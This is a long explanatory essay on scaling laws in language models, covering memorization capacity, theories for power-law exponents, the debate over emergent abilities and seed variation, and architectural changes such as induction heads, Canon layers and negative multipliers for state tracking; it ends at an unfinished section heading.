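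Morris and colleagues also used capacity to predict how well someone could guess, from a model's loss on a passage, whether the passage was in its training data. Guessing gets harder as the data outgrow the model's capacity. They fitted a formula for the success of such guesses, then used it to choose training sets for larger models. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they aimed for scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. The actual scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96.

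If the same limit holds for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues estimate its training text at around 7 terabytes, some 2,000 times as much. The model therefore can't be a lookup table of its training text, and its success on most of that text must come from regularities in it.

### Facts and skills

A storage limit applies well to isolated facts, because a model can't work them out from other knowledge and has to store them. If an institution could have been founded in any of 500 years, specifying the right year takes about 9 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a low estimate of capacity, storing the year takes more than four parameters.

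Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested how closely factual knowledge follows model size. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions, from the well known to the very obscure, and put them to 93 models with public parameter counts ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion. The share of correct answers rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count (R² = 0.91). Estimates of a model's size from its answers are still rough, and can be too high or too low by a factor of up to about three.

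Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router chooses a few of many sub-networks, called experts, to process each token. Such a model has two parameter counts, the total and the number active for each token. Suppose a model has 100 experts with a billion parameters each, uses five of them at a time, and has another 5 billion parameters that it always uses. It has 105 billion total parameters and 10 billion active ones. The total determines how much memory the model occupies, while the active number largely determines how much computation each token takes. For these models, Li found that total parameters predicted factual knowledge better than active parameters did (R² of 0.67 against 0.41).

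Skills such as reasoning and following instructions are much less closely tied to size. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) finds that ability per parameter grows rapidly across successive models. Li cites a doubling time of about 3.5 months, at which matching a model's ability with a tenth of the parameters would take about a year. Li's own example, in which a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, implies a slower rate. The rate depends on how researchers measure ability, and *Densing Law of LLMs* notes that nobody can yet measure ability on an absolute scale.

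By contrast, among 100 models with known release dates, Li found no clear improvement over time in factual knowledge at a given size. This suggests that better training methods can fit skills, but not arbitrary facts, into smaller models. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is a single preprint by one researcher at a company.

The trend in skills also limits what the scaling formula can forecast. Its constants describe one combination of architecture, data and training method, so the loss at a given N and D changes when developers improve any of these.

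### Ability that the count leaves out

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) built the Tiny Recursive Model, a two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It solves grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmarks, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. It got 45% of ARC-AGI-1 right and 8% of the harder ARC-AGI-2. It scored higher than most large language models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, with less than 0.01% of their parameters. Larger models have since overtaken it.

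Part of the explanation is that the network uses its parameters many times. According to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), the model keeps two sets of internal values and updates both with the same small network. It updates one set several times, then the other once, and repeats the cycle. Each pass adds computation but no parameters, just as applying one tent map ten times gave 512 teeth. The comparison with language models is uneven, however, because the tiny network can only do the puzzles it was built for.

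Training computation is a better guide to a model's ability than size alone, but it can also mislead. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 was the first main GPT model to need less training computation than the one before it, although the exact numbers are uncertain. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the further training that follows next-token prediction, and applied it to a smaller model. According to Transformer's news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, training computation had grown about a hundredfold with each earlier generation, and continuing the pattern would have taken 10²⁷ operations for GPT-5.

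The scaling formula predicts the loss from next-token prediction and has no term for post-training, so GPT-5 doesn't contradict it. But ranking GPT-5 and the older model by training computation would have put the older model ahead.

### Why the loss follows a power law

Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws with the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which scientists found in measurements and explained only later. Boyle's law let people predict the pressure of a gas long before anyone derived the law from the motion of molecules. Similarly, an engineer can use L(N, D) without knowing why it holds. Simon and colleagues say that nobody yet knows why loss follows a power law or what sets the exponents.

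General theory gives the formula's shape but not its constants. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the three terms by separating the ideal loss, the limits of a network of size N, and the effects of a finite training run. Theory suggests an exponent of 0.5 for parameters in networks with one hidden layer, and 0.5 is the best possible exponent for data with gradient methods. Both fitted exponents are well below 0.5.

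Another explanation, from Sharma and Kaplan, relates the exponent to the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. A simple version of the argument supposes that the inputs lie near a d-dimensional surface, and that a network with N parameters can divide this surface into about N patches, roughly N^(−1/d) wide, and fit a flat piece to each one. A flat piece's error on a smooth function is proportional to the patch's width squared, and the loss grows with the square of that error, so the loss above its minimum falls as N^(−4/d). With α = 0.34, d would be about 12. The spacing between D training examples also shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the same reasoning gives the same exponent for data. Testing the idea properly requires measuring d without using the loss.

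Bahri and colleagues draw on regression models that are simple enough to solve. In kernel regression, the target is a sum of components, and the kernel determines the order in which the model learns them. Suppose component i contributes error proportional to i^(−(1+a)), and D examples are enough to learn roughly the first D components. The remaining error is the sum over all later components, which is proportional to D^(−a). A model with N fixed features can learn only roughly the first N components, so its remaining error is proportional to N^(−a), with the same exponent.

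Michaud and colleagues suggest instead that a model learns separate skills, a few of them needed often and most rarely. Suppose that the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), and that the model learns the most common skills first. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, the remaining loss falls as N^(−a), where N is the number of parameters. Loss falls more slowly with data, because the model has to see each skill a minimum number of times and rarer skills appear less often. With D tokens it can learn only about D^(1/(1+a)) skills, so the remaining loss falls as D^(−a/(1+a)).

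| Simple version of the explanation | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Data with d dimensions | 4/d | 4/d |
| Regression on ranked components | a | a |
| Separate skills | a | a/(1 + a) |

If skills are separate, Hoffmann's published parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to the published 0.28. The refit's parameter exponent of 0.35 implies a data exponent of 0.26, but its fitted data exponent is 0.37, with a standard error of about 0.02. The refit therefore counts against the simple version of the skills theory and is compatible with equal exponents. Correcting a rounding error and a problem with the fitting program changed which theory looks better.

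Equal exponents don't establish either of the other explanations. In the regression argument, the power law in the loss comes from a power law assumed in the data, so we still need to know why the data have it. That assumption may not be necessary, since Barkeshli and colleagues observed power-law scaling in 2026 on artificial data without any explicit power law, such as random walks on graphs. Simon and colleagues add that the exponents may depend on the architecture and optimizer as well as the data.

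### Predicting an exponent from the text

Ideally, a theory would let us predict a scaling law's exponent from measurements of the text alone. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this for the data exponent, using two measurements.

One is how much earlier text helps with prediction. The best possible loss with n previous tokens is higher than with unlimited context, and this excess shrinks in proportion to n^(−γ). The other is how strongly tokens n places apart are correlated, which falls in proportion to n^(−c).

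A model can use a correlation only if it stands out from chance. With D training tokens, chance fluctuations in a measured correlation are about 1/√D. Correlations at distance n therefore become detectable when n^(−c) is larger than D^(−1/2), which means that the model can look back about D^(1/(2c)) tokens. Putting this distance into the formula for the excess loss gives

excess loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2c))

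For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and c is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. Training on 100 times as much text should let a model use context from about 14 times as far back and should reduce the excess loss to 43% of its earlier value. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers on different amounts of each text, and the measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the margin of error over most of the range. They also plotted a separate learning curve for each length of context. The curves nearly coincided when rescaled using only γ and c, which is a harder test to pass than matching a single slope.

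The prediction depends partly on neural networks, because counting every long passage is impossible and the researchers instead estimated γ from the losses of trained models. Different architectures did give consistent values. The experiments covered contexts of a few tens of tokens, whereas commercial models use contexts of 100,000 or more and train on trillions of tokens. The theory also doesn't cover the exponent for parameters.

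The formula's most important assumption is that a model quickly learns to make good use of all the text within the distance it can look back, so that the distance itself is the main limit. Cagnetta and colleagues found evidence for this in their transformers. They expect the assumption to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks, because the number of possible passages grows exponentially with length and a method with fixed features would need far too many examples. The estimate of chance fluctuations comes from textbook statistics, but treating the network as kernel regression would predict much slower improvement.

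## Are sudden gains in ability real or produced by the way they are measured?

A scaling law forecasts a model's average loss, but most people want to know what the model will be able to do. Loss usually falls smoothly as models grow, while scores on some tasks seem to stay near zero and then rise sharply. A single network can also improve suddenly partway through training, as Nanda's did on modular addition, and a new architecture can have an ability that an older one lacked. The dispute over "emergent abilities" is mainly about cases where a large model succeeds and smaller models of the same design, trained separately, all failed.

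### Abilities that appear only in large models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and lists dozens of examples. In many of the tests, the prompt contained a few solved problems and the model had to solve one more, with no change to its parameters.

GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, the exam questions on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

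Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed trying a different design. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without that change.

Wei and colleagues didn't think an ability requires a fixed number of parameters. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than guessing, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Better training data may explain the difference.

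### How scoring can create a jump

Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 therefore raises the success rate from 12% to 82%.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that this kind of scoring creates many of the reported jumps. They combined the calculation with a scaling law. If the loss per token is ℓ, the model gives the right token a probability of e^(−ℓ), so its success rate on an answer of L tokens is e^(−Lℓ). The table applies this formula to 20-token answers from an invented family of models whose loss halves with every tenfold increase in size.

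| Parameters | Loss per token | Tokens right | Whole answers right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.8 | 45% | 0.00001% | 11 |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 0.03% | 6.6 |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8% | 3.6 |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 14% | 1.9 |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 95% | 37% | 1.0 |

On a chart of how often whole answers are right, the ability would seem to appear between 10 and 100 billion parameters, although nothing special happens to the models there. A small test strengthens this illusion, because the model with 1 billion parameters would get only about one question in 3,000 right and so would probably score zero on a test of 100.

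Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on four GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. With exact scoring, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. When they instead counted the token changes needed to correct the same answers, performance improved steadily with size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact scoring.

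They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench appeared under just two scores, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives a point only if the right option gets the highest probability. This percentage may partly reflect how popular the two scores are. They got more direct evidence by deliberately producing jumps in image networks. In one experiment, the average error in reproducing photographs fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of photographs reproduced with an error below a strict limit rose suddenly.

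In an article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper's conclusion is more cautious. Some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages, but the paper doesn't rule out that language models can have emergent abilities.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. At the opposite extreme, a model might get every token of an answer right or every token wrong, depending on whether it had found the right method. Then 90% of tokens right would mean 90% of answers right, and exact scoring would show the same progress as per-token scoring. How much exact scoring exaggerates a jump therefore depends on how errors cluster.

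### When only a complete answer is useful

For some purposes, exact scoring is the right choice. A phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, and a program with one wrong character may not run. Someone who needs entirely correct answers gains a great deal when the success rate rises from 12% to 82%. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute depends on what a score means for mastery of the task as well as on the score's mathematical form.

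A gain can be real, sudden and still predictable. If engineers can forecast a model's accuracy per token, they can calculate its success rate on whole answers. This is difficult for long answers, because a small error in the forecast greatly changes the predicted success rate. If an answer requires 200 correct tokens, an accuracy of 99% per token gives a success rate of 13%, while 98% gives less than 2%.

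Wei and colleagues had considered exact scoring as an explanation before Schaeffer did, and called it "at best an incomplete explanation". On six of the BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss was already improving at model sizes where the scores were flat, which supports Schaeffer's account. But many of their other examples were classification tasks, where errors don't accumulate over a long answer.

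Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. This explains a jump on one question, but the average over thousands of questions would jump only if many of them crossed the threshold at about the same model size. The scoring rule alone doesn't explain why they would.

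### Thresholds in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models' ability with their loss instead of their size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested copies saved during training on 12 tasks in English and Chinese. Copies with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size.

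On eight of the tasks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, models of all three sizes did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems.

For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the models gave to the right option. This probability changes continuously, but it too began to improve only once the loss was low enough. The curve has no jumps, but it is shaped like a hinge function, so extrapolating from its flat part would predict no improvement. A continuous measure therefore doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

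Schaeffer and colleagues made the jumps of LaMDA models disappear by using the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. Du and colleagues object that this score can improve without any gain in skill. For example, on questions with four options, each correct equally often, a model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so only a score below 0.75 is evidence of skill.

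By Du's calculation, only the largest LaMDA model scored above chance on the four tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues used. The calculation depends on a guess that they had divided the scores by the number of options.

The thresholds come from checkpoints saved during three long training runs, so they are evidence about progress during training as much as about model size. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models separately, on at most 500 billion tokens each, but these scored close to chance on the four tasks. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their mix of training text and their tokenizer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites other sharp changes within single runs, including in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations. It leaves open which sudden changes in behaviour reflect changes in the model's mechanisms.

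### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Researchers usually train only one model of each size, because training is expensive. Two models of different sizes also differ in their random starting weights and often in the order of their training examples. A number called the seed determines these random choices.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured how much scores depend on the random seed. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the scores formed a high cluster and a low cluster. As the models grew, the most common score jumped from the low cluster to the high one, but the share of successful runs rose gradually.

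Training only one model of each size can make a steady rise in average score look like a sudden jump. Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed runs score zero, and that the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises steadily from 9% to 81%, but a researcher who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 0 to 90%, at a size that depends partly on luck.

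Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, so exact scoring doesn't explain the clusters. They also found a real threshold. Transformers with one layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so comparing single runs would overestimate the size of the smallest model that can learn the task.

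Zhao and colleagues tested a language model, a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, using 80 different seeds, and trained the resulting models further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, the models split into a group near zero and a group at 25% (the score from guessing) or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored around the guessing level or higher. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level with only 10% MMLU.

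The models' losses on MMLU also fell into more than one cluster, while their training losses formed only one. Learning the answer format therefore seems to cause part of the jump on MMLU. It probably doesn't explain all of Du's threshold, because performance on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start.

Zhao's experiment on English grammar comes closest to the problem of choosing between exact fits. Transformers learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions such as "Does my unicorn move?" The training questions fit both the correct rule, which follows sentence structure, and a cruder rule based on word order. The researchers then tested the networks on sentences where the two rules disagree. Most networks with six layers applied the correct rule every time, but some never did.

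As with the two-unit network's exact fits, the data are consistent with more than one result, and here the random seed determines which one training reaches. Viewing training as regression gives us reason to expect several possible results, but no way to predict how often each will occur. Nobody trains hundreds of copies of the largest models, so we don't know how often they would split in this way.

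### How often task forecasts work

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often researchers can forecast task scores from loss. A common method transforms the loss, for example by taking its exponential, and fits a straight line to the scores. Of the 46 tasks they examined from an earlier study, only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough for this method to work.

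The method failed on tasks where scores improved suddenly, but also on tasks where they got worse with scale, changed direction, varied too much or showed no trend. Some of the 61% therefore reflects ordinary forecasting problems, so the figure is not the share of abilities that are emergent.

Some of the failures also depend on how the experiment was set up. On the CommonsenseQA test, scores followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another, which used fewer answer options and differed in other details. On BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models had too narrow a range of losses. On a question-answering task, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two training datasets looked better. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may overcome some of these difficulties.

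Careful tuning of hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that engineers choose before training, helps make forecasts of loss reliable. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million. They could not fit a reliable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, but the law was accurate when they tried 256.

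They rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they reach the same loss, so they don't use the law to forecast task scores directly. An engineer can use loss to choose the better of two designs without knowing in advance what either will be able to do. The finding is hard to reconcile with Zhao's result, in which MMLU performance split into clusters but training loss didn't. Both could be right if the seed matters mainly near the size at which models can first learn a task.

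Researchers are also looking for better signals than average loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses the probabilities that a model assigns while reading an expert's solution. A model that can't solve the problem may still give high probability to the crucial steps, so these measures can improve before its score does. They follow smooth power laws during training, so researchers can extrapolate from early copies of a model. But recognizing the next step in an expert's solution is easier than finding the whole solution unaided, so researchers need to check how well one predicts the other for each kind of task.

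Language models can't yet forecast scores reliably. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 predicted later scores from the earlier part of a run. Across eight data sources, neither did better overall than assuming the latest score would stay the same, although both did better on two of the sources. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the full context of the run as well as the curve raised its error by 27%. These forecasts concerned progress within a run, which is a different problem from predicting a larger model's abilities before training it.

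### A smooth average made of steps

Average loss contains little information about any one ability. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it reduces the loss on those tokens from 3 to 0.5. The probability of the right token rises from 5% to 61%, which could turn failure into success on a task that depends on the skill. But the average loss, which is about 2, falls by only 0.00025, too little to notice.

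Thousands of sudden gains at different model sizes can add up to a smooth curve, as in Michaud and colleagues' explanation of scaling laws. Schaeffer and colleagues find the idea interesting and point out that a task might need several skills at once, so a model could have most of them and still fail.

The curve-fitting description accounts well for average loss, and it helps explain jumps that appear because only exact answers get credit. Predicting a particular ability requires more information, including how the score depends on individual tokens and how much results vary between seeds. Forecasts are most reliable when a graded measure has already begun to improve in several runs. When scores are still flat, as GPT-3's were on Word in Context, we can't tell from a smooth loss curve whether a larger model will succeed.

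## Why can one change of architecture make a new ability appear?

Sometimes a model fails because of its architecture, and a small change to the architecture removes the failure. Not every failure is of this kind. When GPT-3 failed on Word in Context, its developers suspected the architecture, but a larger model later passed without the change they proposed. Regression has a simple example of a failure that does come from the form of the model. Suppose the data come from a sine wave, y = sin x, and an analyst fits a polynomial. Every non-constant polynomial eventually goes to plus or minus infinity, while the wave stays between −1 and 1, so no polynomial follows it indefinitely. The ninth-degree polynomial that best matches the wave near zero gives 0.145 at x = 3, where the true value is 0.141. At x = 10 it gives about 1,448, while the true value is −0.54.

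A polynomial fitted to a sine wave fails beyond the data, and raising its degree only moves the failure further out. But if the analyst adds sin x to the list of basis functions, least squares gives it a coefficient of 1 and everything else a coefficient of 0, and the fit is right everywhere. The data, the loss and the fitting method are the same. A polynomial of high enough degree can also fit any fixed stretch of the wave well, so the new term changes how many parameters the fit needs and what happens beyond the data.

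### How attention works

A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in its input, and each layer updates these vectors. Attention is the only part of a standard transformer that moves information from one token's vector to another's.

Attention consists of several units called heads. From the vector at each position, a head computes three more vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the head multiplies that position's query, entry by entry, by the key at the same position and at each earlier one. Adding up the products for each key gives a score for the key's position. The head then averages the values at these positions, with weights proportional to e^score. If three positions score 4, 0 and 0, their weights are about 96%, 2% and 2%, so the head copies almost all of its information from one position. A position never receives information from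 later tokens, because those include the token the model is being trained to predict.

Statisticians call this formula a kernel smoother, which predicts by taking an average weighted by similarity. They apply it to training examples, whereas an attention head applies it to the prompt, using a similarity measure learned in training.

### Continuing a pattern from the prompt

Suppose each word is one token, and a passage contains "Mrs Dursley" and later another "Mrs". A good guess for the next token is "Dursley". More generally, after A B … A, the guess is B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines the attention heads that make this guess, called induction heads.

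The mechanism needs two layers. In the first, a head at "Dursley" attends to the position just before it and adds a record of "Mrs" to the vector at "Dursley". In the second, a head at the later "Mrs" computes a query that matches any position whose preceding token was "Mrs". The key at "Dursley" includes that record, so "Dursley" gets a high score. The head copies the value from "Dursley", which raises the model's probability for "Dursley" as the next token. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in the training text, so it differs from a table of common word pairs.

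With a single layer, the key at "Dursley" depends only on that token and its position, so it contains nothing about "Mrs" for a query to match. The later "Mrs" can attend to the earlier "Mrs", but the vector there contains nothing about "Dursley", which comes after it.

A one-layer transformer can overcome this by collecting most of the passage at one position and processing it there, but it must be much larger to do so. In an experiment on copying 500 tokens, Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that a one-layer transformer needed vectors of at least 128 numbers, while 16 were enough with two layers. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that can solve the task. As with Telgarsky's sawtooth, an extra layer lets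 a much smaller network compute the function.

### A jump during training

In-context learning means that a model gets better at a task by using material in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. Olsson and colleagues measured it by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. A model that makes good use of the earlier text should predict the later token better.

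In models with two or more layers, the difference was below 0.15 early in training. It rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the right token gets about 49% more probability, on geometric average, at position 500 than at position 50. Models of very different sizes reached about the same figure. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the improvement was large enough to show as a bump in the average loss. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

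The changes on individual tokens fit this explanation. During the jump, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of a Harry Potter book, where the name had already appeared. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because each earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that training on longer contexts delays the jump.

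Two things that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. If one-layer models lack only a record of the previous token, supplying that record should be enough. The researchers mixed each position's key with the key before it:

new key(j) = s × key(j) + (1 − s) × key(j − 1)

Training sets the mixing proportion s, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. When s is near 0, the key at "Dursley" is almost the same as the key of "Mrs", and a single layer can complete the pattern. With these "smeared" keys, one-layer models showed the jump, which they had not shown with ordinary keys, and deeper models showed it earlier. The change adds one parameter per head.

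Removing induction heads from small models without hidden layers between the attention layers eliminated nearly all of their in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on them, and for some they had only 15 saved copies from all of training. They also consider whether the jump marks when a network learns to combine its layers, which would make mechanisms other than induction heads possible too. The smeared keys are evidence against this as a full explanation, because a one-layer model has no second attention layer to combine with the first.

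### Canon layers

Allen-Zhu generalized the idea of giving each position direct access to its neighbours. A Canon layer, named after the musical form, adds a weighted sum of nearby vectors to the vector at position t:

h′(t) = h(t) + w₀h(t) + w₁h(t − 1) + w₂h(t − 2) + w₃h(t − 3)

Each of the weights w₀ to w₃ is a list of parameters, one for each entry of the vector. Smeared keys affect only the keys in attention and reach back one token. Canon layers reach back three tokens, and designers can put them at four places in each layer of the network. They add less than half a percent to the parameter count of a small transformer.

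To test them, Allen-Zhu trained small networks on artificial tasks that each isolate one skill. In one task, the network gets a shuffled list of links and has to work out where a given number of steps leads from a starting point. For example, if the links are C→A, A→B and B→C, two steps from C lead to B. The network has to answer without writing down the steps in between. A standard transformer trained on up to eight steps scored close to zero on four-step questions. With Canon layers, the same network got more than half of the eight-step questions right.

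In a harder version, each link took up 10 to 14 tokens, far more than the four that a Canon layer combines. The standard transformer failed completely, while the version with Canon layers reached high accuracy at 16 steps. The layers must therefore do more than reveal the previous token. Allen-Zhu proposes that they build better representations of names that span several tokens, which attention can then match. Canon layers with fixed random weights also produced large gains, so the extra route between neighbouring tokens seems to matter more than its exact weights.

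Every network in these comparisons had the same limited amount of training. Allen-Zhu therefore treats a failure as evidence that a network learns a skill slowly, and leaves open whether it could learn the skill eventually.

Allen-Zhu (2026), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether gains on artificial tasks carry over to ordinary text, using 64 training runs on one or two trillion tokens. For transformers with 8 billion parameters, Canon layers (together with a reduced form of position encoding) raised the MMLU score from 60.6% to 62.4%. They also let a model reach a given MMLU score with about 30% less text. Earlier runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens had mostly failed to show the benefit, because random variation between runs could change scores by two to four points. The small artificial tasks were therefore a better guide to which design would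 perform best at scale than a moderately large run on real text.

They were a poor guide to what the winner would be able to do. In one test, models were given three people's birth years and told that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. They then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing scores 33%, and no model reliably did better, with or without Canon layers. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50% when the prompt contained nothing else, but lost most of that advantage when it included 500 tokens of background text. An architecture that learns to follow 16 links when the training data consist of links may not learn to follow two links when trained on general text. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple reasoning examples early in training.

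### Tracking parity

Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so its cost per token grows with the length of the text. Linear recurrent networks avoid this by keeping a state of fixed size. In the simplest case the state is one number, h, and each token updates it:

h(t) = a × h(t − 1) + b

The network computes the multiplier a and the added term b from the current token. Mamba and DeltaNet are well-known designs of this kind, with much larger states.

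For such a network, a good test is the parity of a sequence of bits, which is whether it has contained an odd number of 1s so far. This is the simplest case of state tracking, working out the current state of something from a series of updates. If the state starts at 1, and the network multiplies it by −1 at each 1 and by 1 at each 0, its sign records the parity. For the input 1, 1, 0, 1:

| | Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
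|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| State | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The final state is −1, which is correct because the sequence has three 1s. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) emphasizes that the multiplier has to depend on the input as well as being negative. A network that multiplied by −1 at every token would end at 1 here, because it would count the 0 too.

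Mamba and DeltaNet confined the multipliers to the range from 0 to 1, which makes it hard to track whether a long run of 1s has an odd or even length. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, a state that starts at 0 becomes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and approaches 2. Eventually the differences are too small for the computer to store, and the state is the same after an odd number of 1s as after an even number. With a = 1 and b = 1, the state counts 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the rest of the network has to tell odd from even for ever larger numbers. In the usual 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so the count stops increasing.

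Sarrof and colleagues proved in 2024 that networks like Mamba can't compute parity for inputs of every length with finite precision. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues extended the proof to designs such as DeltaNet in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024). Adding more layers of the same kind doesn't help. They then changed the range of the multiplier applied to the network's state. If the network computes a number s between 0 and 1, using 2s − 1 as the multiplier gives a range from −1 to 1, with no extra parameters or computation. Repeated multiplication still can't make the state grow out of control, because the multiplier's size never exceeds 1.

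Grazzi and colleagues trained both versions on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. The table gives the best of three runs, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Network | Range of multipliers | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

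The results on modular arithmetic also fit the theory, as DeltaNet gained much more than Mamba. Counting modulo 3 requires a state that cycles through three values. Repeated multiplication by the same real number between −1 and 1 can't produce this cycle, because it makes the state settle down or alternate between two values. Rotating the state by 120° at each step does produce it. Mamba can't rotate its state because it multiplies each number in the state separately. DeltaNet with the wider range can reflect its state in a direction that depends on the current token, and two reflections in different directions make a rotation.

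After n ones, the state in the parity table is (−1)ⁿ, which equals cos(πn), a wave like the earlier sine wave. Multipliers between 0 and 1 can produce curves that decay, level off or grow steadily, but not curves that oscillate forever. Allowing a multiplier of −1 makes such a wave possible, and allowing a rotation of 120° adds one that repeats every three steps.

The ability isn't new to neural networks. A recent version of the LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s with a nonlinear update, also scored 1.00 on parity, while a transformer scored 0.02. The nonlinear update is hard to compute for many tokens at once, which makes training slow. The linear designs leave it out to speed up training.

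When Grazzi and colleagues trained language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, the wider range left average loss on text about the same or slightly worse, although DeltaNet improved on code and mathematics. An engineer who compared the two versions only by average loss would have had no reason to choose the one that can compute parity.

### Copying from a fixed memory

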